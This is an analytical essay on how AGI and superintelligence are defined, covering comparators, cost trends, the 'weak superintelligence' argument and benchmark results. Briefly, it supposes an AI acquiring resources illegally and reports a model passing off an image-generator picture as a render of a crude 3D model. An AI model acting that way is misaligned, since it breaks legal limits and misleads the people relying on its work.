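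In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He writes that "no human has this type of intelligence", and asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. Aguirre treats full AGI as a synonym for superhuman general-purpose AI, so the first AGI is superhuman by his definition. He reserves "superintelligence" for a further step, at which AI outperforms the combined expertise of humanity.

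The composite is less impressive when the comparator is the median adult. Few people match the median at everything, but doing so does not put a system ahead of any specialist. The choice of comparator also changes the date at which an AI counts as human-level. Suppose the best person at each of the five skills is four times as good as a typical person. After two years, the AI's scores against the best people are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.25, the same as its scores against typical people at the start. It has just become human-level by the ordinary standard but is still two years away from meeting Aguirre's.

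Whether AI will move quickly from typical human ability to the best human ability is an open question. Good believed that going from an ordinary baby to Newton would cost only a little more. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, replied to a common version of this idea, which infers from the similar sizes of human brains that AI will reach Einstein's ability soon after it reaches ordinary ability. Grace found that this argument "does not work in a straightforward way", though a more careful look at the evidence might still support it.

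### Speed, copies and cost

An AI whose answers were only as good as a person's might still do much more than a person. AI Impacts notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. It also notes that signals travel about a million times faster through optical fibre than along nerves. These figures compare the speed of parts rather than of whole minds, since a single chip cycle accomplishes very little and a model may need an enormous number of them to produce one sentence.

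Copying seems a firmer advantage. *From AGI to ASI* notes that engineers can copy a program's memory as well as its code. If one AI spent a year learning a job, its owner could have a thousand experienced workers the next morning. Identical copies could also pool what they learn by sharing the adjustments that training makes to each of them. Sharing experience has limits, because watching a record of another agent's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence also argues that slow communication has helped people by forcing them to form deep models of the world and of one another, and a machine that can exchange everything might never need to form such models.

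The effect on the five scores depends on whether they measure the quality of work or the amount done in a year. In year two, a thousand copies of the AI still negotiate only as well as a typical person, so a measure of quality doesn't change. If the scores measure the amount of work, the copies raise even the lowest one a thousandfold, provided there are a thousand separate negotiations to conduct.

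All of this takes computing power, so the difference between human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost matters here too. AI Impacts holds that even the expensive kind would be important. An AI that cost a billion dollars a year could still alarm governments or try to acquire resources illegally. But an early system could be much slower than a person as well as more expensive.

Human-level AI could become as cheap as human labour soon after it first appears, or years later. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. A billion-dollar workload would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. At that rate, an AI that initially cost ten times as much as a person would match the human price in about 20 months, and one that cost 1,000 times as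 much would match it in about five years.

Superintelligence at any cost could arrive before AGI at human cost. Suppose the AI in the example costs 1,000 times a human wage when it becomes human-level in year two. The same abilities would cost no more than a human wage five years later, in year seven. If the most expensive systems keep doubling in ability every year, even their weakest skill would by then be 32 times human level.

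Researchers disagree about whether costs are rising. The philosopher Toby Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable AI agents is rising exponentially. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, uses METR's data to argue the opposite. Time horizons doubled about every three months even when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost. That suggests a short delay for the kinds of task METR measures, which are mostly in software.

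AI may lose its cost advantage over people in harder research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up a program that people had already optimised heavily. Human experts needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% speedup. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but METR estimated that the models became more expensive than people after spending between $0 and $3,300. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-5.5, and METR stresses that the figure for human labour is very uncertain.

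### What the lowest score proves

Let s₁ to sₙ be an AI's scores on *n* skills, where 1 means equal to the comparator. Let *k* be a number well above 1, such as 4, that marks the start of "far above". Two conditions are then easy to confuse:

- Human-level at everything: min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ 1
- Far superhuman at everything: min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ k

If progress is smooth, the lowest score is exactly 1 when an AI first meets the human-level condition, so it cannot also be 4. Grace's argument therefore proves that the first human-level AI is superhuman at most skills and human-level at its weakest. It does not prove that this AI is far superhuman at virtually every skill, and its premises rule out the AI being far superhuman at every skill.

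By this argument, the first human-level AI would meet some definitions of superhuman AI but not others. AI Impacts calls a set of AI systems "superhuman" if together they reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially exceed it on some. The five-skill AI meets that standard in year two. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This is more demanding because it compares the AI with the best people instead of typical ones, and requires it to be much better than them. If the best people are four times as good as typical ones, and "much better" means another factor of four, the AI's lowest score has to reach 16 on the original scale. It gets there in year six, four years after it became human-level.

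"Virtually all" allows some exceptions, and the gap between AGI and ASI depends on how many. In year two, four of the AI's five skills are already at least four times human level. One exception in five is too many, but if there were 100 skills and only negotiation were still below that level, most people would accept 99 out of 100 as virtually all. So AGI and ASI could coincide if a single skill lagged far behind the rest, but there would be a long stretch between them if twenty skills lagged together. We can't infer which of these to expect from the argument from uneven skills, because it assumes only that the skills do not all arrive at once.

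Progress also comes in jumps because companies release new models at intervals. If a new version of the five-skill AI came out every 18 months, the first release would score about 0.7 for negotiation and the second would score 2. The second release would be the first human-level AI, and even its weakest skill would be at twice human level. Large jumps therefore shorten the time between reaching the two thresholds.

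Another way to reach a stronger conclusion is to change the aggregation rule partway through the argument. Moeller writes in *Simon Moeller's Shortform* that by the time AI systems are at human level on all dimensions, "they will be super-human overall". This is true if "overall" means some kind of average. In year two, the five scores have an arithmetic mean of 12.2, a geometric mean of 7.0 and a harmonic mean of 3.4, while their minimum is 1. But anyone who uses an average to call the system superhuman should use the same average to decide when it became human-level. By the arithmetic mean, the AI was already above human level at the start, with a score of 3.05, even though it was very bad at negotiating.

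Fourati considers the minimum too blunt for tracking progress because it changes only when the weakest skill improves. In the example, someone watching only the lowest score would see it go from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1 and miss every other change. But the minimum is the only rule that fits when deciding whether a system meets a definition that uses the word "every".

### Whether the last weakness matters

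The gap between "most" and "virtually all" may be too small to matter. AI Impacts imagines an AI that can do every job except waiting tables, and falls short there only because a few customers prefer human waiters. Strictly, it has not replaced people in all economically useful work, but the exception would make little difference. On this view, an AI that was far superhuman at nearly everything and ordinary at one thing would be a superintelligence for all practical purposes.

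*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20%. The economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production (1993) explains how a single weakness can matter so much. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the theory, as *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) describes it, a firm's output is its workers' outputs multiplied together, so one worker's poor performance reduces the value of everyone else's work.

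The same arithmetic applies to a project with five steps that must all succeed. If an AI succeeds at four of them 99% of the time and at the fifth 50% of the time, the project succeeds 48% of the time. Making the four strong steps perfect raises this only to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% raises it to 95%.

Being superhuman at most skills doesn't guarantee being superhuman at most tasks. Suppose each task draws on three of the five skills, and performance is limited by the weakest of them. There are ten such combinations of skills, and six include negotiation. In year two, the AI would therefore be superhuman at four of the five skills but only human-level at six of the ten tasks. This assumption is extreme, since strong skills can often make up for weak ones. Chess computers, for example, beat grandmasters by calculating further ahead, not by having better intuition. Still,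 the calculation shows that even "superhuman on most tasks" depends on an assumption about how tasks combine skills.

A real case falls between these extremes. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". One of his examples is a study in which GPT-4.1, with the right prompts and support, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which synthesise the medical research on a question. It did in two days what would normally take about 12 years of work, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but because of them a person still had to handle the unusual cases.

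The weakness prevented full automation but left most of the speed-up intact. How much a weakness reduces the speed-up depends partly on where in the job it falls. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend on both how many tasks AI can do and how those tasks are arranged in a workflow. If the steps that need a person all come at the end, the AI can do everything else in one run, but if they are scattered through the job, it has to keep stopping to wait.

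A different reply is that the last weakness will soon disappear. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) observes that AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and was settling century-old conjectures every week by August 2026. Companies also focus on whatever is holding their systems back. Mollick gives the example of image generation. Once models could draw legible text, they could suddenly make good presentation slides, because they could already do the intellectual part. Many people expect AI to speed up this progress by taking over AI research and fixing its own weaknesses.

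In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner accepts that this may happen but gives reasons why some weaknesses could last. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, but nobody can check a business strategy until years later. Some jobs depend on knowledge that no one has written down. For example, a colleague of Toner's manages research grants through several awkward university websites, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. Other work involves opponents trying to make the AI fail, or requires hands-on laboratory experience.

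If Toner is right, average progress is a poor guide to the time between AGI and ASI. A lowest score of 1 has to double twice to reach 4. Two doublings would take six months at the pace METR found for contest mathematics, and more than three years at the pace of Tesla's self-driving software. The last skill to reach human level is more likely to be one that improves slowly, since slow progress is one of the main reasons a skill would come last.

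## The argument that present systems are already a weak superintelligence

Grace's argument is about a future AI whose weakest skill has just reached human level. Some people see no need to wait for it. In their view, present systems are already as general as an ordinary person and more able than nearly everyone, which makes them a superintelligence, though a weak one. The reasoning has four premises:

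1. A definition of general intelligence must include ordinary people.
2. Present systems meet every condition that ordinary people meet.
3. Present systems also exceed nearly everyone in knowledge, languages, speed and much expert work.
4. A general system that exceeds nearly everyone is superintelligent.

The conclusion follows if every word keeps the same meaning throughout, but the premises come from different people. Four academics made the best-known case for the first two premises, and they distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. People in online discussions in late 2025 often called present systems "weak ASI", and complained that whenever AI met a standard, experts replaced it with a harder one.

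### General intelligence as something ordinary people have

An online post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, objects to definitions that ask AI to do anything a human can do on a computer. Einstein was human, so they also ask for whatever Einstein could do. AGI then seems far away because AI has not met a standard that almost no person meets either. The post proposes a scale that starts inside the human range:

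| Term | Meaning in the post |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reasons at human level, but may lack such things as long-term memory or perception |
| Strong AGI | Does everything the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI | Matches the best humans at everything |
| Strong ASI | Is far above the best humans |

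The post's author thought that baby AGI already existed and weak AGI was almost here. The author accepts the first premise but would reject the fourth, because even a weak ASI on this scale has to match the best person at every task.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar point in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). The models of the time invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they argued that fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which they called "a whole other project". A critic who won't accept an AI as general until it stops making mistakes is therefore applying a standard that no person could meet.

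One reader of the post argued that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most people, because everything interesting that humanity does is beyond most people. The reader added that people have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will assume that anything called AGI has the powers they read about. The post's author answered that these fears were about superintelligence. Bostrom's book, for example, is about superintelligence, and the scenario *AI 2027* blames ASI for human extinction.

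The answer is right about Bostrom, but "AGI" has also often meant more than average ability. No ordinary person could do all the industrial and military work in Gubrud's 1997 definition, or most of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the charter's definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, disputed this in January 2026 and called for clearer milestones. Whether or not Ball is right, the argument cannot use the charter's definition, because it starts by counting ordinary people as generally intelligent and they don't meet that definition.

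The first premise is therefore a proposal about what "general intelligence" should mean, not a report of how people have used "AGI". The proposal is persuasive because people are the standard example of general intelligence. But it assumes that people are generally intelligent, which Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues deny.

The premise also supports the argument less than it appears to. It rules out any condition that ordinary people fail, such as proving new theorems or speaking 100 languages. But a definition could still require abilities that nearly all adults have and that may be hard for a machine, such as remembering last month or finding the way around an unfamiliar building.

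### The case that present systems qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from the common idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Feser 2026, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*). Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

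They set no exact threshold. Instead they compare AI with clear cases: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not. They also point out that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge from what people say and do, and become more confident as the evidence builds up. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence:

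- The *Turing-test level* requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The *expert level* requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The *superhuman level* requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judge that the best language models meet the first two levels. Few people meet the third, so by the first premise, general intelligence cannot require it. AI has since produced major mathematical proofs, so even that level no longer looks out of reach.

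Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, also fooled some of the judges. Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level answers are better evidence of depth, though a system that wins a medal may lack many other abilities that a human medalist would have.

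Much of the comment answers objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, and the readers who commented there give several of the replies:

| Objection to language models | Reply |
|---|---|
| They make things up | People also have false memories, and assert them confidently |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech |
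| They do not set their own goals | An oracle that only answered questions, but answered them accurately, would be intelligent |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |

The last reply works only if intelligence means skill. By Chollet's definition, the master who took a year is more intelligent, so the objection stands.

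The reply about false memories also overlooks that a model's mistakes are harder to predict than a person's. One reader on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly which topics they are weak on, and would probably make more of their mistakes there. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows how people and models can make a similar number of errors and still differ in how well they detect when they might be wrong.

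Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues change their standard. They begin with the tasks a human can do, then answer critics who mention tasks involving movement by saying that requiring a body is biased towards humans. But a definition based on human tasks is bound to favour humans, and dropping the tasks machines can't do makes the second premise easier to satisfy.

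Each reply also relies on a different being that lacks one item on the list. Hawking could barely move but set his own goals and remembered his life. The chess master learned slowly but had a body. The imagined oracle never acted on its own but was always right. These cases show that no single item is necessary, but not that a system could lack all of them and still qualify. A school can do without a building, or exams, or paid teachers, but we might hesitate to call something a school if it lacked all three.

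*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. If that is right, it matters how many abilities a system lacks as well as which ones. Chen and colleagues' positive evidence still counts, because a system that reasons well across many subjects has most of these abilities. But the second premise refers to "every condition", so having most of the abilities is not enough to establish it.

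### Objections that no performance could answer

Some philosophers reject the premise regardless of what the systems can do. Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence, because a large enough table of ready-made answers would pass any typed test. Nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who wrote it. Such a table could never exist in practice, because a single message of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it is beside the point, because the example shows that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

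Maudlin adds that the same answer can be good evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person and poor evidence when it comes from a computer. We know that the person has a brain like ours and is not secretly using a phone, whereas we know that engineers built the computer to produce such answers.

Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and that skill in mathematics or language merely follows from it. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however convincing it is, because we know what kind of methods magicians use. He also suspects that the definition in *Nature* is circular, since a "cognitive" task may just mean one that takes intelligence.

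Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered objections of this kind. They distinguish the empirical claim that a certain type of AI will fail a test from the prescriptive claim that passing the test doesn't count unless engineers built the system in a certain way. They reject prescriptive claims and say critics should improve a test that isn't good enough.

This dispute is about what intelligence is, so better test results won't settle it. It also matters little for the rest of the argument. If Feser is right, a computer that made every scientific discovery of the next century would still have no intelligence, but it would meet most of the definitions of AGI and superintelligence in use, because those definitions concern what a system achieves. Readers who share Feser's view can replace "general intelligence" with "general ability" and consider the same four premises.

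### Learning a job

A more serious problem for the second premise is that early definitions emphasised learning. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed aiming for "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of human jobs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent claims of success depend on redefining it as good scores on benchmarks. Supporters of the argument say that critics keep raising the standard for AGI, while these critics say that supporters have lowered it.

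A supporter can reply that Nilsson's standard conflicts with the first premise. No ordinary person could learn every human job, and many could never become surgeons or theoretical physicists, however long they trained. This is a good objection to the word "any", but it doesn't rule out a weaker condition. Most adults can start an unfamiliar job, such as running a hotel's reception desk, become useful within a few weeks and keep improving for months. Since ordinary people meet this condition, the second premise requires present systems to meet it too.

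In the discussion of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a reader suggested defining AGI as AI that can do every computer task as well as a median person after a month's training. This avoids comparing AI unfairly with untrained people. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but we would still expect an AGI to play a reasonable game. The post's author agreed, provided the AI could have the same training.

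The evidence in *Nature* does not test this, because the Turing test took minutes and the International Mathematical Olympiad takes two days. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 weakens the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that AI is brittle in new situations, but those games also take people only minutes to learn. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a worker with that score would have to relearn the job every morning. Newer systems that keep notes may do much better, but nobody has shown that one can learn an ordinary job over several months, as a new employee does.

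Another commenter on Daily Nous compares the gaps in language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome. People with the syndrome have great difficulty forming new memories, but the commenter does not think this means they lack general intelligence. That seems right, and it suggests that lasting memory isn't necessary for general intelligence. But it doesn't defend the premise as stated, which is about the criteria ordinary people meet. A supporter could weaken the premise to say that present systems have enough of the abilities of ordinary people to count as general. That version is plausible, though people could disagree about what counts as "enough".

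### Better than nearly everyone

The third premise has the most evidence. Todd describes models' superhuman reading and recall, and they also command more languages than any person does. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that developers train the most advanced models on far more text than a human could read. A model can also draft a report in less time than most people would need to read the instructions.

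For specialised skills, though, being better than nearly everyone is a low bar. About 13 million people speak Hungarian, or fewer than two in 1,000, so a student who has finished a beginners' course speaks it better than over 99% of humanity. The same is true of organic chemistry, maritime law and playing the oboe. Among the mathematically gifted students who enter the Putnam competition in the United States, the median score in many years is 0 or 1 out of 120. Someone who solved one problem would be ahead of nearly everyone alive at that kind of mathematics, but far behind the winners.

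The premise also depends on how people count tasks. A model that can translate between any two of 150 languages can do 22,350 kinds of translation, counting each direction separately, and it beats nearly everyone at almost all of them. If each kind counts as one task, just as planning a day's errands does, the model could fail at thousands of everyday activities and still exceed nearly everyone on most tasks. Weighting tasks by how often people do them would give a very different result.

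Some knowledge never reaches the training data. A comment on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, says that legal scholars have found language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested explanation is that the models learn from written judgments, which sometimes leave out the reasons that decided the case. A model could therefore know more published law than any judge and still predict a court's decisions less accurately than a judge would.

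Another commenter there thinks that Chen and colleagues set a low standard when it suits them. Chen and colleagues say it would be unfair to expect one AI to match specialists in every field, because no person does. The commenter replies that AI has vast memory, data and computing power, and would expect a person with the same resources to do at least as well. The commenter suggests that a fairer test might limit the machine to as much energy and space as a human has, and compares present AI to a cannonball that travels as far as a bird flies, whose engineers then announce that they have achieved flight.

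The complaint about resources doesn't undermine the first premise, which is about how well a system performs rather than how efficiently. A crane is stronger than a person even though it uses more energy, and a system can give better legal advice however much electricity it uses. The complaint does bear on the second premise, because the extra resources could let a system do well on a test without having the flexibility that the same result would indicate in a person.

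The plural "present systems" is also a problem, because the argument needs a single system that satisfies both the second and third premises. Otherwise a chess engine, a calculator and a translation program would together count as superhuman at three things, even though none of them is general. The best language models of 2026 mostly avoid this problem, since one model does well in many fields.

Scientific American also objected that AI still relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes counted as progress. This reliance limits how far the systems can improve themselves, but it doesn't refute the third premise. Most employees work towards goals someone else has set, and an AI could still do the work better than nearly all of them.

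### From "most people" to "the best people"

The argument for the fourth premise is that if ordinary human intelligence is the normal amount, anything with more must be "super". But half of all people have more than the median amount, and nobody calls them superintelligent. Requiring a system to be above 99% of people does not solve the problem, because about 80 million people are in the top 1% at any given skill.

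A supporter would answer that those 80 million are different people for each skill. A system in the top 1% at every skill would be unlike any person, so it seems reasonable to have a word for such a system.

Such a system could still be worse than the best person in every field. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 fields, each person is the best in a different field, and an AI comes second in all of them. The AI beats 99 of the 100 people in each field, and outperforms any one person in 99 of the 100 fields. It is clearly the most able individual in the group, and everyone else would probably want its help. But in every field, one person is better and can find its mistakes.

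This AI is not superintelligent under either Good's or Bostrom's definition, because both compare a machine with the best person in each field. *From AGI to ASI* uses an even stricter definition. The fourth premise replaces "above most people" with "far above everyone", and the first three premises don't justify that change.

The charge that critics keep raising the standard has some force for AGI, because people once treated chess and conversation as signs of real intelligence and stopped once machines managed them. It doesn't apply to superintelligence, because Good had already set that standard above the cleverest people in 1965. An AI that surpasses most people doesn't meet it.

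The best reply is that the argument concludes only that present systems are a *weak* superintelligence. If "weak superintelligence" just means exceeding nearly all individuals on most tasks, the fourth premise is true by definition. But weak superintelligence is then no longer a kind of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. This definition also conflicts with the scale in *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, where a weak ASI must match the best humans at everything. Two people could therefore agree that "weak ASI is here" and disagree about whether AI has caught up with the best mathematicians, surgeons and diplomats.

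Chen blames much of the disagreement about AGI on a related confusion. He told Johnson that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence", so people demand perfection from a system that only has to be as general as a person. *Turing cycles* argues that the comment itself invites this confusion. It separates the two ideas but slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence" and associate with the androids of science fiction. Even the companies use the term loosely. After Brockman welcomed reporters to the age of AGI, one asked whether this was a formal announcement. According to Huxiu, he replied that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept.

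### Definitions that make the argument work

The argument is logically valid under any pair of definitions that its supporters apply consistently, but whether its premises are true depends on the definitions. The meaning of "general" matters for the first two premises.

| Meaning of "general" | Does it include ordinary people? | Do present systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and strong ability in several domains (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for tasks that take minutes or hours |
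| Everything people can typically do (Legg) | Yes, roughly | No, while they fail at some common tasks |
| Able to learn an ordinary job over months | Yes | Nobody has shown this |
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | Many would lose points | GPT-5 did not, and newer models have no published score |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | The first premise has already failed |

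The fourth premise depends on the meaning of "superintelligent".

| Meaning of "superintelligent" | Is exceeding nearly everyone enough? |
|---|---|
| Exceeds nearly all individuals on most tasks | Yes, by definition |
| Matches the best humans at everything | No |
| Outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks (Google DeepMind's top level) | No |
| Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (Bostrom, 1998) | No |
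| Outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks (*From AGI to ASI*) | No |

On the definitions in the first row of each table, therefore, the best present systems are generally intelligent and a weak superintelligence, provided that the list of tasks doesn't give too much weight to specialised knowledge. A supporter who prefers Legg's definition of "general" would first have to show that the system can do every common task. One who prefers Bostrom's definition of "superintelligent" would need a much stronger third premise, that present systems far exceed the best specialists in practically every field. Knowing 150 languages and passing graduate exams is not enough to establish that.

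## Breadth: what general systems still cannot do

The argument that present systems are already a weak superintelligence holds only if they are at least as general as ordinary people. On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society published an assessment of the model against tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. It covers many tests because no single one is generally accepted.

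### The older tests

Astra has been tested directly on ARC-AGI-3, one of the newest benchmarks, which consists of unfamiliar games. But the computer scientist Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that this benchmark measures only one part of human intelligence.

AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for two older tests. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to converse like a person. In the Lovelace test, it has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. A new model can usually do what its predecessors did, but for Astra this is an assumption, not a test result.

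Some of the other proposed tests were impractical. Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The robot student test requires a machine to earn a university degree, and Nilsson's employment test requires it to do ordinary human jobs. Neither of the last two could be completed in the week since Astra's launch.

Astra has therefore neither passed nor failed much of the list. Most recent benchmarks don't have a pass mark either, so someone still has to decide what percentage a general system should score.

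### One model's scores, from 98% to 41%

OpenAI published Astra's scores on several dozen benchmarks. Four of them cover very different kinds of work:

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long tasks with checkable outcomes | 53.6% | 59.3% |
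| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra's mathematics score is more than twice its office-work score, but this doesn't mean it is more than twice as good at mathematics, because the scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Few people could solve even one of these mathematics problems. A trained office worker might complete nearly all the workflows, or might struggle with them as much as Astra does. OpenAI's tables don't show which, because they compare Astra only with other AI models.

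Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Nearly everyone alive would do far worse, even though the score may look mediocre. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so the share of tasks Astra finished completely could be lower. It also covers only tasks that work without an internet connection.

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, 吴 (2026) attributes the spread to how clear the tasks are. 吴 argues that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails in long processes with vague goals. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table, but it fits the middle less well because the tasks in Agents' Last Exam also have checkable outcomes.

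### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index compares AI directly with people on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The average project takes a professional about 25 hours and pays about $580. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to Scale Labs, which helps run the index, three people judge each result and the majority decides.

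The best system scored 2.5% when the index launched. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for Astra.

The failures can be hard to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was crude and untextured. Long projects were no harder for the models than short ones. In minutes, they could finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

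Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, or about 99 of 240, far fewer than the professionals, who together completed them all. But each field has only about ten projects, so a freelancer who knew one trade might complete ten, and one who knew five might complete 50. Fable 5.2 therefore falls short of the relevant specialist on most projects, but completes more of them than almost any individual could. Its score is evidence against AGI when compared with the specialists' combined result, and evidence for weak superintelligence when compared with what one person could do.

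Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra scored 65% on average. This means that they met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, not that they finished two-thirds of the tasks. Work that meets two-thirds of its requirements can be worth much less than two-thirds of the finished product, since someone has to find what is wrong and fix it. Epoch later tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

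### Why benchmark scores overstate breadth

Grading benchmark answers by computer is much cheaper than having people do it, so designers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check. Training also works best on these tasks, so the tasks that are easiest to test are often the ones AI systems have been trained on most.

Suppose a computer can check the results of 40% of the tasks in a job. An AI succeeds at 90% of those tasks and 40% of the others, so it can do 60% of the job's tasks. If 80% of the questions in a benchmark come from the checkable part, the AI will score 80%. Although every answer is graded correctly, the score overstates the share of the job's tasks the AI can do by 20 percentage points.

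The Center for AI Safety found a similar problem when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in professional software and inspecting it, and current AI is weak at that kind of computer use.

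Human judges don't remove every bias from a benchmark. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a brief and the files it needs. A working freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with changes of mind, so a system could complete all 240 projects and still be unable to run a freelance business.

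New benchmarks also favor difficult tasks, which makes AI look narrower than it is. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark on which every model already scores 100%, so new benchmarks leave out many things that AI does well, such as answering routine emails. Hong and colleagues note that designers often choose the difficulty to measure progress over earlier models, without comparing the models with people. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI is less able than people. Nobody knows how far this bias offsets the preference for checkable tasks, which makes AI look broader than it is.

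### Adding up different systems

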